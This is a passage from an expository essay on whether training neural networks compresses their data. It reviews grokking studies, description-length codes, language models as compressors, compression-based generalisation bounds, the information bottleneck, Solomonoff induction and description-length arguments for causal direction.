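Efficiency, as Varma and colleagues define it, depends on the size of the weights, which is a poor measure of complexity. DeMoss and colleagues point out that a network whose weights all equal 10 is no more complicated than one whose weights all equal 1. They estimate complexity by compressing the network itself, much as JPEG compresses a photograph by discarding detail that people won't notice:

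1. Simplify each weight matrix by keeping only its strongest directions, if that saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the size.

A search repeats these steps with different amounts of simplification and rounding, then keeps the smallest file that passes the check. The main plots use a generous tolerance, $\epsilon = 1$, which lets a network that was almost certain of every answer lose detail until it gives the right answers a typical probability of about 37%. Complexity rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation at other tolerances too.

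The result depends on a good compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 directly to the weights, the compressed sizes were more than ten times larger and hardly changed during training, because random detail left over from the starting weights hid everything else. Rounding alone did not reveal the rise and fall in some networks trained with weight decay. A study may therefore find no compression only because its compressor was weak.

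Part of the measured fall in complexity could come from the design of the experiment. In their main runs, DeMoss and colleagues used a regulariser that penalises the effective rank of the weight matrices, and the first step of their measurement makes low-rank matrices come out as less complex. Unregularised networks stayed complex and never generalised, so regularisation mattered, but this comparison can't show that falling complexity caused the generalisation.

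The networks did not become small in absolute terms either. For addition and multiplication modulo 113, DeMoss and colleagues trained them on about 2,550 equations, whose answers could be listed in roughly 2.2 kilobytes. None of the networks compressed to less than a kilobyte, as they would have to for a generalisation bound based on compressed size to guarantee anything.

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measure the complexity of the function a network computes instead of the complexity of its weights. Their linear mapping number estimates how many different linear rules the network applies to its inputs. For each pair of inputs, they move in a straight line from one input's first-layer activations to the other's in 20 equal steps, and measure how closely the outputs also follow a straight line. A score of 1 means that one linear rule covers both inputs. The scores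 for all pairs form a matrix, and the linear mapping number is the effective rank of that matrix.

Suppose four inputs form two pairs, with scores of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The matrix then has singular values of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the linear mapping number is 2. The number is always 1 for a network without activation functions, however large its weights.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects, and XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. In all three tasks the linear mapping number, their measure of a network's complexity, fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, roughly in line with the test loss. They examined every layer in the addition task, and only the first hidden layer showed this pattern clearly.

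In the XOR task, the number fell to about 15, rose to about 20 after the network had generalised, and then fell again. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest that the network switched between two correct methods. One would use a separate rule for each of the four possible input pairs at each of the five digits, making 20 rules. The other would treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, making 15. They didn't look inside the network to check this. If they are right, a network that already generalises perfectly can still move to a more complicated solution for a while.

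### Whether grokking needs regularisation

Nanda and colleagues, like DeMoss and colleagues, saw no grokking without regularisation, which conflicts with Power and colleagues' best-known run. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a possible reason. When a network with very large starting weights was trained on handwritten digits, rounding errors eventually stopped it from improving. Weight decay helped by shrinking the weights until the errors went away. Some failures to generalise may therefore reflect limited numerical precision rather than the lack of a preference for simple solutions. The paper also found that networks can grok modular addition without weight decay, and that they use a similarly small set of frequencies, although it describes this check as superficial.

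*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay in a simplified model. In that model, regularisation can change the length of the delay or make the target accuracy unreachable. Experiments show both effects. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks with 12,000 parameters were trained on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.

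The best strength varies with the network and optimiser. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), it was 5,000 times higher for a transformer than for a plain layered network, mostly because the two used different optimisers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that as the modulus grows, networks grok reliably over a narrower range of sizes. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size it sampled showed a delay in all ten runs.

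The delay in grokking depends partly on the training set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, text and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other methods that don't use neural networks, and could induce it by adding irrelevant inputs. DeMoss and colleagues regard grokking as a sign of poor regularisation, but think it makes the change from memorising to generalising easier to study.

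### From arithmetic tables to language models

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, propose that all deep networks first fit their data quickly and then compress it slowly, a claim they call speculative. They trained transformers without weight decay on modular division and on permutations of five objects. In both tasks, the hidden layers began to lose information about the inputs at about the same time as test accuracy began to rise and test loss began its second descent.

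Events that coincide in two small tasks needn't share a cause. The timing also casts doubt on whether the first phase, fitting, leads directly to the second, compression. On the permutation task, the hidden layers began to lose information at around 100,000 steps, but Power and colleagues' networks had fitted their training data on the same task within 10,000 steps. Compression may therefore start long after fitting ends.

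Networks train thousands of times over on arithmetic tables, which are small, free of noise and follow exact rules, whereas language models see most of their text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low, and tested each version on mathematics, code and other questions after light fine-tuning. They matched groups of training texts with similar test questions and found that the model succeeded on the questions after it had memorised the texts, with a longer delay for texts it memorised later. They found no single moment at which the whole model generalised.

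OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. Li, Fan and Zhou found that the routes taken by different texts became more similar after the model's loss on those texts had settled, and they interpret this as a shift towards reusable knowledge. But they grouped questions by the training step at which the model's answers became reliably correct, so the grouping itself partly accounts for the sharp jump in each group's accuracy. They also acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it, which earlier studies might have counted as generalisation.

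Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text and tested whether each gave a grammatical sentence, such as "the boy has broken it", a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, such as "the boy has broke it". They then separated the sentence pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not.

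For five grammatical patterns, the models generally reached 80% accuracy first on the phrases they had seen and later on the others. A sixth pattern showed no delay, and Muckatira and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such a long delay, so the sizes of the two groups can't explain it. But phrases that occur in web text probably contain words that are more common, which a model would learn sooner anyway.

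Muckatira and colleagues also measured how many bits the 60-million-parameter model needed to encode the unseen grammatical phrases. This number fell mostly during the delay, as one would expect if generalising involves compression. But the differences between the model's activations for the two sentences of each pair spread over more dimensions after it generalised. In DeMoss and colleagues' arithmetic networks, by contrast, the effective rank of the weights fell. These results don't contradict each other, because one study measured activations and the other measured weights, but a model can evidently get better at compressing text while using more dimensions to represent its grammar.

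## In what sense training a network compresses its data

Muckatira and colleagues counted the bits their model needed to encode a phrase, using an exact link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability $p$ to a symbol, a good code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode it. A symbol predicted at 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, one at 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one at 0.01 takes 6.6 bits.

Arithmetic coding encodes a whole message in a bit or two more than the sum of its symbols' individual code lengths. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next symbol a share equal to its predicted probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that occurs, divides that share in the same way, and continues until the message ends. After three symbols with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the interval is 1/16 wide. Specifying a number inside it takes about 4 bits,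 the sum of the three code lengths. A receiver with the same model recovers the symbols from that number by making the same divisions.

The sum of these code lengths over a data set is the loss that language models and most image classifiers minimise, apart from a change of units. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) therefore describe ordinary language-model training as having a maximum-compression objective in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding an "e" to a file makes its compressed version 6 bits shorter than adding a "q" would, one can treat "e" as 64 times as probable as "q" as the next character.

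However, the receiver also needs the model. A network that has memorised its training set can encode that set in almost no bits, but only because its weights contain the answers. Whether training compresses the data therefore depends on how one counts the bits needed to send the weights.

### Who pays for the model

The obvious way is a two-part code. The sender transmits the weights $\theta$, then uses the network's predictions to encode the labels $y_i$ of inputs $x_i$ that the receiver already has:

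$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Sending a trained network's weights is a poor way to compress labels when the network is overparameterised. Without a model, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, bits to send, for a total of about 166,000 bits. Sending a network with only a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits.

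A prequential code never sends the weights. The sender and the receiver agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and the random seed. They then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender encodes the first block of labels without a model, at 3.32 bits each.
2. Both sides train identical networks on that block.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it with an identical network.
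4. Both sides retrain on all the labels so far and repeat the process.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels. The first 100 cost 332 bits. If the next 300 cost 1.5 bits each and the last 600 cost 0.5 bits each, the total is 1,082 bits, compared with 3,322 without a model. In general, the length is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\hat\theta(k)}(y_k \mid x_k)$$

where $\hat\theta(k)$ are the weights after training on the blocks before the one that contains example $k$.

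Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared these codes with a variational code, which saves bits by sending the weights imprecisely. In a variational code, the sender picks a distribution $\beta$ over weights that all work about equally well. The cost of the model is the divergence of $\beta$ from a distribution that both sides agreed on beforehand, so a loosely specified weight costs less than an exact one. These are the lengths for the training labels, in thousands of bits:

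| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Two-part, weights in a random subspace | over 9.3 | over 93 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they cover only the weights. The subspace figures use the intrinsic dimensions reported by Li and colleagues, whose networks reached only 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10, so correcting their mistakes would make the codes much longer. The prequential codes came from networks with test accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and about 93% on CIFAR-10.

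The poor variational results surprised Blier and Ollivier, since variational training explicitly minimises the length of the variational code. It also favoured small networks with low test accuracy. Blier and Ollivier leave the cause open, but suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect, that the distributions they used may have been too simple, or that averaging over weights may itself underfit.

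The prequential result shows how a network with millions of weights can have a short description. After decoding the last label, the receiver can train on the full set and get exactly the sender's final weights. Anyone who has the images and the training program therefore needs only about 45,000 further bits to reconstruct the CIFAR-10 network. Most of the digits in its weights come from the images, the random seed and the arithmetic of training, and add no information about the labels.

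Random labels remove this saving. Blier and Ollivier prove that no code, whatever model it uses, can be expected to shorten them. For CIFAR-10, the chance of saving more than 21 bits out of 166,000 is below one in a million. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that a network can fit such labels perfectly. Encoding the weights then takes as many bits as the fit saves on the labels, so the network fits the data without compressing it. In a variational code for real MNIST labels, information in the weights made up about half the length. With random labels, the weights ended up holding no information, and the code was as long as one that uses no model.

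A short prequential code is evidence that the training procedure as a whole learns from few examples. Poor predictions early in training can add many bits to the code. The best CIFAR-10 network predicted labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but its cumulative code length only fell below that of encoding the labels without a model after 5,000. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code further by switching between models as the data grew.

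These codes also cover only the labels. A CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits before compression and its label takes 3.32 bits, so a classifier compresses a tiny part of its data set and can ignore almost everything about how the photographs were produced. The premise that compression yields a model of the generating process is more plausible for a language model, which has to predict the text itself.

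### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues used language models with arithmetic coding to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded speech. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. LZMA2 is the general-purpose method used by 7zip, while PNG and FLAC are designed for images and audio.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
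|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| The same, counting its weights | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| The same, counting its weights | 1,408.9 | 1,453.4 | 1,423.1 |

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed the data still further, to 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech, although it was trained mostly on text. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have adapted to the patterns in each 2,048-byte piece while processing it. Not every model trained on text can do this. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

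Counting the weights reverses the result for large models. Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, 14 times as much as the data. On text, the model saves about 0.14 gigabytes more per gigabyte than LZMA2 does, so it would have to compress roughly 100 gigabytes of similar text before its output and weights together were smaller than LZMA2's output. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the size of a data set limits how large a model can usefully be as a compressor. A larger model predicts better, but beyond some size its extra weights take up more space than the better predictions save.

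One gigabyte is tiny compared with what these models train on, so it is a harsh test of whether training compresses the training data. The model in the earlier example has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If its predictions encode the text at an average of 3 bits per token, the text takes 45 trillion bits, while the weights, at 16 bits each, take 0.128 trillion, or about 0.3% as much. Even a two-part code, which counts both the weights and the encoded text, then compresses the data, since storing each token as a plain number would take about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000.

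Training on each text only once also amounts to a prequential code. Each batch's loss comes from a network that has not yet learned from that batch, so the sum of the losses over the whole run is the length of the code. The receiver would need only that code and the training program to reconstruct the text. For large language models, the second premise is therefore almost true by definition, because lower loss throughout training means a shorter description of the text. This doesn't establish how close that description is to the shortest possible one.

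### From a short description to a guarantee

A network with a short description is unlikely to fit many training examples by luck. Suppose a network gets 20% of all inputs wrong. The chance that it gets 1,000 random training examples right is $0.8^{1000}$, or about $2^{-322}$. A fixed code can describe at most $2^{300}$ networks in 300 bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them has this error rate and still fits all 1,000 examples is at most about one in four million. If training finds a network with a 300-bit description that fits all the examples, it almost certainly gets fewer than 20% of inputs wrong.

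The general version follows from the bound that gives each function a weight before anyone sees the data. A code that spends $L(h)$ bits on a function $h$ corresponds to a weight of $2^{-L(h)}$, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to one kilobyte is guaranteed a gap of at most 24 percentage points. At ten kilobytes, the guarantee weakens to about 75 points. Useful bounds for networks with millions of parameters, such as the bound Wilson cites, therefore require extreme compression. A network with no known short description may still generalise well, perhaps because it has one but nobody has found the right code for it.

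For a language model, the result depends on what counts as one example. If the 8-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens are treated as independent examples, the formula limits the gap between training and test error to about 5 percentage points, even with the weights uncompressed at 16 bits per parameter. But tokens in the same document depend heavily on one another. If the independent examples are documents of 1,000 tokens, there are only 15 billion of them, and the bound exceeds 100 points. Lowering it to 20 points would require compressing the network to about 0.2 bits per parameter. A guarantee for language models therefore needs either very strong compression or a more careful treatment of the dependence between tokens. Either way, it covers only text from the same sources as the training data.

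The short prequential codes can't go directly into this formula, because they describe a network to someone who already has the training images, whereas the guarantee requires a code chosen before anyone draws the examples. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They start from the regret, which is the prequential length minus the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the fully trained network. In the example with 1,000 labels, the regret would be 1,062 bits if the final network could encode them all in 20 bits.

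Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as a description length of the trained weights, namely the number of bits needed to identify the weights for someone who knows the inputs, the training procedure and how labels depend on inputs. The proof assumes that the trained network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as one could by inferring them from the weights. Yang and colleagues expect this assumption to hold when many different labellings lead to the same weights, but they admit that nobody can check it directly for real networks.

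The condition seems unlikely to hold in practice. Changing one label changes the gradients, so with millions of finely specified weights, almost every labelling should produce different weights. The labels could then be recovered from the weights, and the network would have to assign probability 1 to every training label. The description length may also be very small. When training is deterministic, it can't exceed the uncertainty about the labels given the images, which is close to zero for clear photographs.

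The step from the regret to generalisation has a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues consider a fixed pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set, and their code for a network has to specify which examples went into training. Suppose the pool has two training and two test examples. There are six ways to split it, so specifying the split multiplies the code's probability by 1/6. If a labelling gets two of the four examples wrong, the chance that both mistakes land in the test set is also 1/6. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than the code's probability, so it can't exclude this one.

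The same calculation works for any number of examples and any training error. The theorems are true, but their bounds for both deterministic and randomised training therefore always allow every test example to be wrong, however small the regret is. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying the split alone takes about 39,000 bits. A short code fixed in advance still implies a small gap between training and test error, as the ordinary guarantee states.

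Yang and colleagues measured the regret of 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with these two measures. But the regret is partly a measurement of the gap it predicts, because each block's code length is the loss of a network on examples it has not trained on, and about half the labels are encoded after the network has trained on nearly half the data. The regret is therefore useful for comparing networks without a separate test set, but its correlation with the gap is weak evidence that compression causes generalisation.

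### Compressing representations instead

A network can also compress its inputs as it processes them, by discarding details that don't affect the prediction. This is lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, whereas all the codes above recover the data exactly. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay for general readers, Conklin argues that discarding detail makes generalisation possible, because inputs that call for the same response end up close together.

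The information bottleneck makes this precise. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the thing to predict and $Z$ the network's representation. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits that the representation reveals about the input, and $I(Y;Z)$ is the number it reveals about the answer. The best representation minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the answer matters. Suppose there are eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs. A representation that identifies the photograph holds 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the species. A representation that records only the species holds 1 bit about each, so it discards two bits and loses nothing useful.

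Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that during training a network's representation first gains information about the answer, then loses irrelevant information about the input, and that this second phase produces generalisation. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks trained on MNIST. Saxe and colleagues then objected that the second phase can depend on the type of activation function, and Goldfeld and colleagues objected that networks can generalise without this phase.

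A single tanh unit shows how an activation function could produce apparent compression. Early studies measured information by sorting activations into bins. Suppose the unit computes $\tanh(wx)$ for eight equally likely inputs, ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4, and the bins are 0.2 wide. At $w = 0.2$ the eight outputs fall into eight different bins, so the measured information is 3 bits. At $w = 2$ every output is so close to −1 or 1 that only two bins are occupied, and the measured information drops to 1 bit. The unit still gives a different output for every input, so it has discarded no information. For a ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0, wx)$, the measured information is 2 bits at both values of $w$.

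Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in language models. Using 10,000 samples of web text, they scaled every activation vector to the same length and measured how the directions spread out. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, information about the output rose first. Roughly when the loss levelled off, information about the input began to fall slowly, and it kept falling through most of training. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from efficient compression.

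Because the method ignores the length of the vectors, growing activations alone can't produce the fall. But directions can still cluster without any information disappearing, so the objection to binning still partly applies. The method also can't measure most of the context. The samples were up to 512 tokens long, but it relates activations only to spans of one to four tokens, because longer ones recur too rarely. For the longer of these spans, information about the output also fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the text before and after a given point comes from the same source, so a model can hardly compress one without the other.

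They also compared 47 language models on six benchmarks. Average performance had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of bits the activations carry about the output per bit about the input, and 0.76 with how well the activations distinguish answers people prefer from ones they reject. What information a model keeps may therefore matter more than how efficiently it compresses, though the models differed in too many ways for the comparison to separate the two.

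A compressed representation doesn't require a compressed network. A network could store the label of every training image in a lookup table and output only that label. Its representation would hold at most 3.32 bits about each CIFAR-10 image, all of them useful, so it would look ideal by the bottleneck's standard even though the weights contained the memorised data. Yang and colleagues cite an example of this kind and prove a partial link between the two kinds of compression, which is that a short description of the weights limits how much the map from images to representations can depend on the training set. The reverse does not follow, so evidence of compressed representations can't establish that a network is a short description of its data.

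### Training as a search for short programs

Sutskever's argument is about compressing data together with the model. He wanted to explain why training on unlabelled data $X$ helps with a separate task that has its own data $Y$. Suppose a compressor shrinks a large unlabelled collection of photographs to 100 megabytes and a smaller labelled collection to 10, but shrinks both together to 104. The 6 megabytes saved reflect structure that the two collections share, and a better compressor would find more of it.

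The ideal compressed length of $Y$ given $X$ is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity $K(Y \mid X)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $Y$ with $X$ as input. No compressor can beat this length by more than the length of its own code, because the shortest program is never longer than one that contains the compressor and runs it. Someone who had the shortest program could be sure of having extracted nearly everything in $X$ that helps compress $Y$.

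Networks can't consult an enormous data set while making a prediction, so Sutskever uses a standard result:

$$K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y \mid X) + O(\log K(X,Y))$$

Compressing both data sets together is therefore nearly as good as compressing one with access to the other. In practice, training a single network to predict all the data compresses them together, provided it doesn't overfit. As evidence, he pointed to a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which transformers learned to predict images pixel by pixel. When a model predicted pixels better, a simple classifier could also use its internal activations to identify more accurately what an image showed.

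The essay *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* gives a similar example, with ImageNet photographs as $X$ and the CIFAR-10 labels as $Y$. A program that can learn a representation from the photographs needs to contain only the few weights of a final layer to predict the labels. Without the photographs, it would have to contain the weights of a whole network. The essay also objects that using $K(Y \mid X)$ is unnecessary, since one could aim for the shortest program for all the data from the start. Its more important objection is that the theory ignores running time. With unlimited computing power, one could search through every program and would not need neural networks.

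The argument is weakest where it moves from the ideal compressor to gradient descent. The theorem shows that the shortest program compresses at least about as well as a network, but it doesn't limit how much worse the network may be. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, yet the digits pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness. A network trained to predict the next digit would presumably do no better than chance, and making it larger wouldn't obviously help. Sutskever's claim that larger networks come closer to the ideal is therefore a conjecture about the kinds of data people care about.

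The program-synthesis hypothesis adds the claim that networks contain programs, in the sense of computations built from small pieces that each work on only a few inputs. The clearest example is the circle algorithm for modular addition. Another example is in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car detector uses detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn use detectors for simpler shapes that also help detect other objects.

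A mathematical argument supports the view that the functions networks learn have some special structure. To approximate every smooth function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, any continuous method needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where $r$ measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 inputs, $r = 2$ and an error of 0.1, that is about $10^{50}$ parameters. Photographs have far more inputs, yet networks with a few million parameters classify them well, so classifying photographs can't be like approximating an arbitrary smooth function. This would make sense if the learned functions were built from small pieces. Other kinds of structure, such as dependence on only a few underlying variables, might also explain it, and the argument doesn't show which structure they have.

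The hypothesis also lacks a definition of which program a network has learned. The function alone doesn't determine the program, because a lookup table and the circle algorithm give identical answers on a complete addition table. A definition would therefore have to use the weights, but these vary continuously, whereas programs are discrete. Suppose a network adds the output of some subroutine, multiplied by a weight $c$, to its answer. As $c$ falls from 1 to 0, the behaviour changes smoothly, and there is no particular value at which the subroutine stops being part of the program. Defenders of the hypothesis acknowledge the problem and hope that singular learning theory will help, since it studies how units can drop out of a network's computation. Nobody has yet used it to define a space of programs that matches the weights of real networks.

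The best evidence that trained networks learn programs comes from small or unusually constrained networks, and most other networks look messy inside. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a computer's transistors would look just as messy to someone who knew nothing about its software. That is a fair reason not to treat messiness as a refutation, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test until someone can specify what a network without a program would look like.

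Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss rather than searching through programs in order of length, so it needs partial solutions to reduce the loss. Networks generalise badly on parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even, because partial solutions to it don't help. With seven inputs, knowing any six leaves the answer undetermined, so a network that has learned to use only six has gained nothing. An exhaustive search in order of length would find the parity rule early because the rule is short.

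## Whether the shortest description of data names its causes

Parity shows that gradient descent can miss a short program. Even if training always found the shortest one, the premise that this program describes the causes of the data would need a separate argument, because a program can reproduce data without resembling whatever produced them. The case for the premise rests mainly on Ray Solomonoff's theorem about ideal prediction and on a principle about causes that Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed in 2008.

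### What Solomonoff's theorem guarantees

In the 1960s Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every process a computer could simulate, including random ones. Each process $\nu$ starts with a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A process with a 10-bit program therefore starts with about 1,000 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. The predictor takes the weighted average of all the processes' predictions. After each symbol, it multiplies each process's weight by the probability that process gave to the symbol, so processes that predict badly soon have little effect on the average.

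Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give the theorem in a modern form. Suppose the data come from a process $\mu$, and call Solomonoff's predictor $\xi$. With their definitions,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\sum_{a}\bigl(\mu(a \mid x_{<t})-\xi(a \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols so far and $a$ runs over the possible next ones. If the process has a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error can't exceed about 693, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that is an average of less than 0.0007 per symbol.

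The proof uses the link between prediction and compression. The average includes the true process $\mu$ with a weight of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the probability it gives any sequence is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability under $\mu$. The predictor's code for the data is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits longer than the ideal code, and the predictor can't keep making large errors without exceeding that limit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that, for any computable process, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

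This guarantee covers only predictions. If the ball and its shadow always move together, no clip can change the relative weights of the ball-first and shadow-first programs, so the predictor can keep weight on both forever while predicting every frame correctly.

The theorem is also about an average over all programs, whereas the premise is about the shortest one. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studied predictions based only on the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. These predictions converge when the process is deterministic and computable, but in general they don't when it is random.

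A trained network can at best approximate the ideal predictor, and Li and Teng show that a small average error can hide a large error on a rare process. Suppose the ideal predictor initially gives one deterministic sequence a probability of about one in a million, or $2^{-20}$. An imperfect copy could recognise this sequence and then guess at random for 10,000 symbols. On average, this would add less than 0.01 bits to its code length, but its total squared error on that sequence would be about 5,000. If the sequence has a 20-bit program, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most about 14. Averaged over processes according to their weights, the extra error stays proportional to the extra code length. A situation that someone has deliberately altered may be one of the rare cases if the training data contain few like it.

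### Why the causal description might be shorter

Janzing and Schölkopf's principle adds an assumption about the world. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, explain the idea with the altitude and temperature of cities in one climate zone. Where people built their cities doesn't affect how temperature falls with altitude. If a city were lifted into the air, one could work out how much colder it would get, but heating every house in it would not change its altitude.

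Let $X$ be altitude and $Y$ temperature. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose that if $X$ causes $Y$, knowing $P(X)$ does not help to shorten the description of $P(Y \mid X)$. The two are then algorithmically independent, and describing them separately wastes nothing:

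$$K(P(X,Y)) \approx K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X))$$

With more variables, the sum has one term for each variable's distribution given its direct causes. Splitting the joint distribution the wrong way usually produces parts that share information, so describing them separately repeats some of it.

In their main example, $X$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $Y = \mu + \lambda X$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, so the values of $Y$ form two bell curves. In the causal direction, $P(X)$ needs no adjustable numbers and $P(Y \mid X)$ needs three. In the other direction, $P(Y)$ alone needs all three. $P(X \mid Y)$ needs two more, because the probability that $X = 1$ given $Y$ follows an S-shaped curve whose position depends on $\mu$ and whose steepness depends on $\lambda/\sigma^2$. At 32 bits per number, the causal description takes 96 bits and the reverse takes 160. If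 $Y$ caused $X$, it would be a strange coincidence for the S-curve to have exactly the position and steepness implied by the bell curves.

A counting argument explains why this should be typical. Suppose there are 1,000 possible distributions for the cause and 1,000 possible mechanisms. Choosing one of each takes about 20 bits. The distribution of the effect depends on both choices, so it can take a million forms, and describing it takes about 20 bits. The same is true of the reversed mechanism, so describing the two separately takes about 40 bits. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the reverse description is at most about twice as long as the causal one.

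The principle also connects description length to interventions. If the mechanism is independent of how its inputs are distributed, it should stay the same when someone changes those inputs. But the principle is an assumption about nature, and *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) still lists it among its postulates. It can fail, for example, when an engineer designs a machine to suit the inputs it will receive. Janzing and Schölkopf would treat the resulting overlap between the machine and its inputs as a sign of a further causal link. If no arrangement of arrows gives independent parts, they reject every arrangement and suspect something else, such as a hidden common cause.

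The saving appears only if the two parts must be described separately. The joint distribution in the example needs three numbers whichever variable comes first, because a program that starts with $Y$ can reuse $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$. The same holds for the data. As Marx and Vreeken point out, the shortest program for $x$ followed by the shortest way to get $y$ from it is as long as the reverse, up to a constant. The shortest description of the data therefore doesn't show which variable is the cause. The causal direction comes from requiring separate descriptions, and nothing in ordinary training imposes that requirement on a network.

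One could argue that a reverse program that reuses the three numbers is the causal model with some added calculations. That seems fair for two bell curves, but it is less helpful for a large network, because one would have to find the causal model inside the network's calculations before using it to predict the effect of an intervention.

Choosing the right causal direction also shortens the description very little. Marx and Vreeken prove that if both models match the true distribution, the expected number of bits needed to encode the data is the same in each direction, so any difference in total length must come from describing the models. In the example, this difference is 64 bits. If each pair of values takes 10 bits to encode, a million pairs take 10 million bits, and the difference is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total.

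### Two causal models with the same code length

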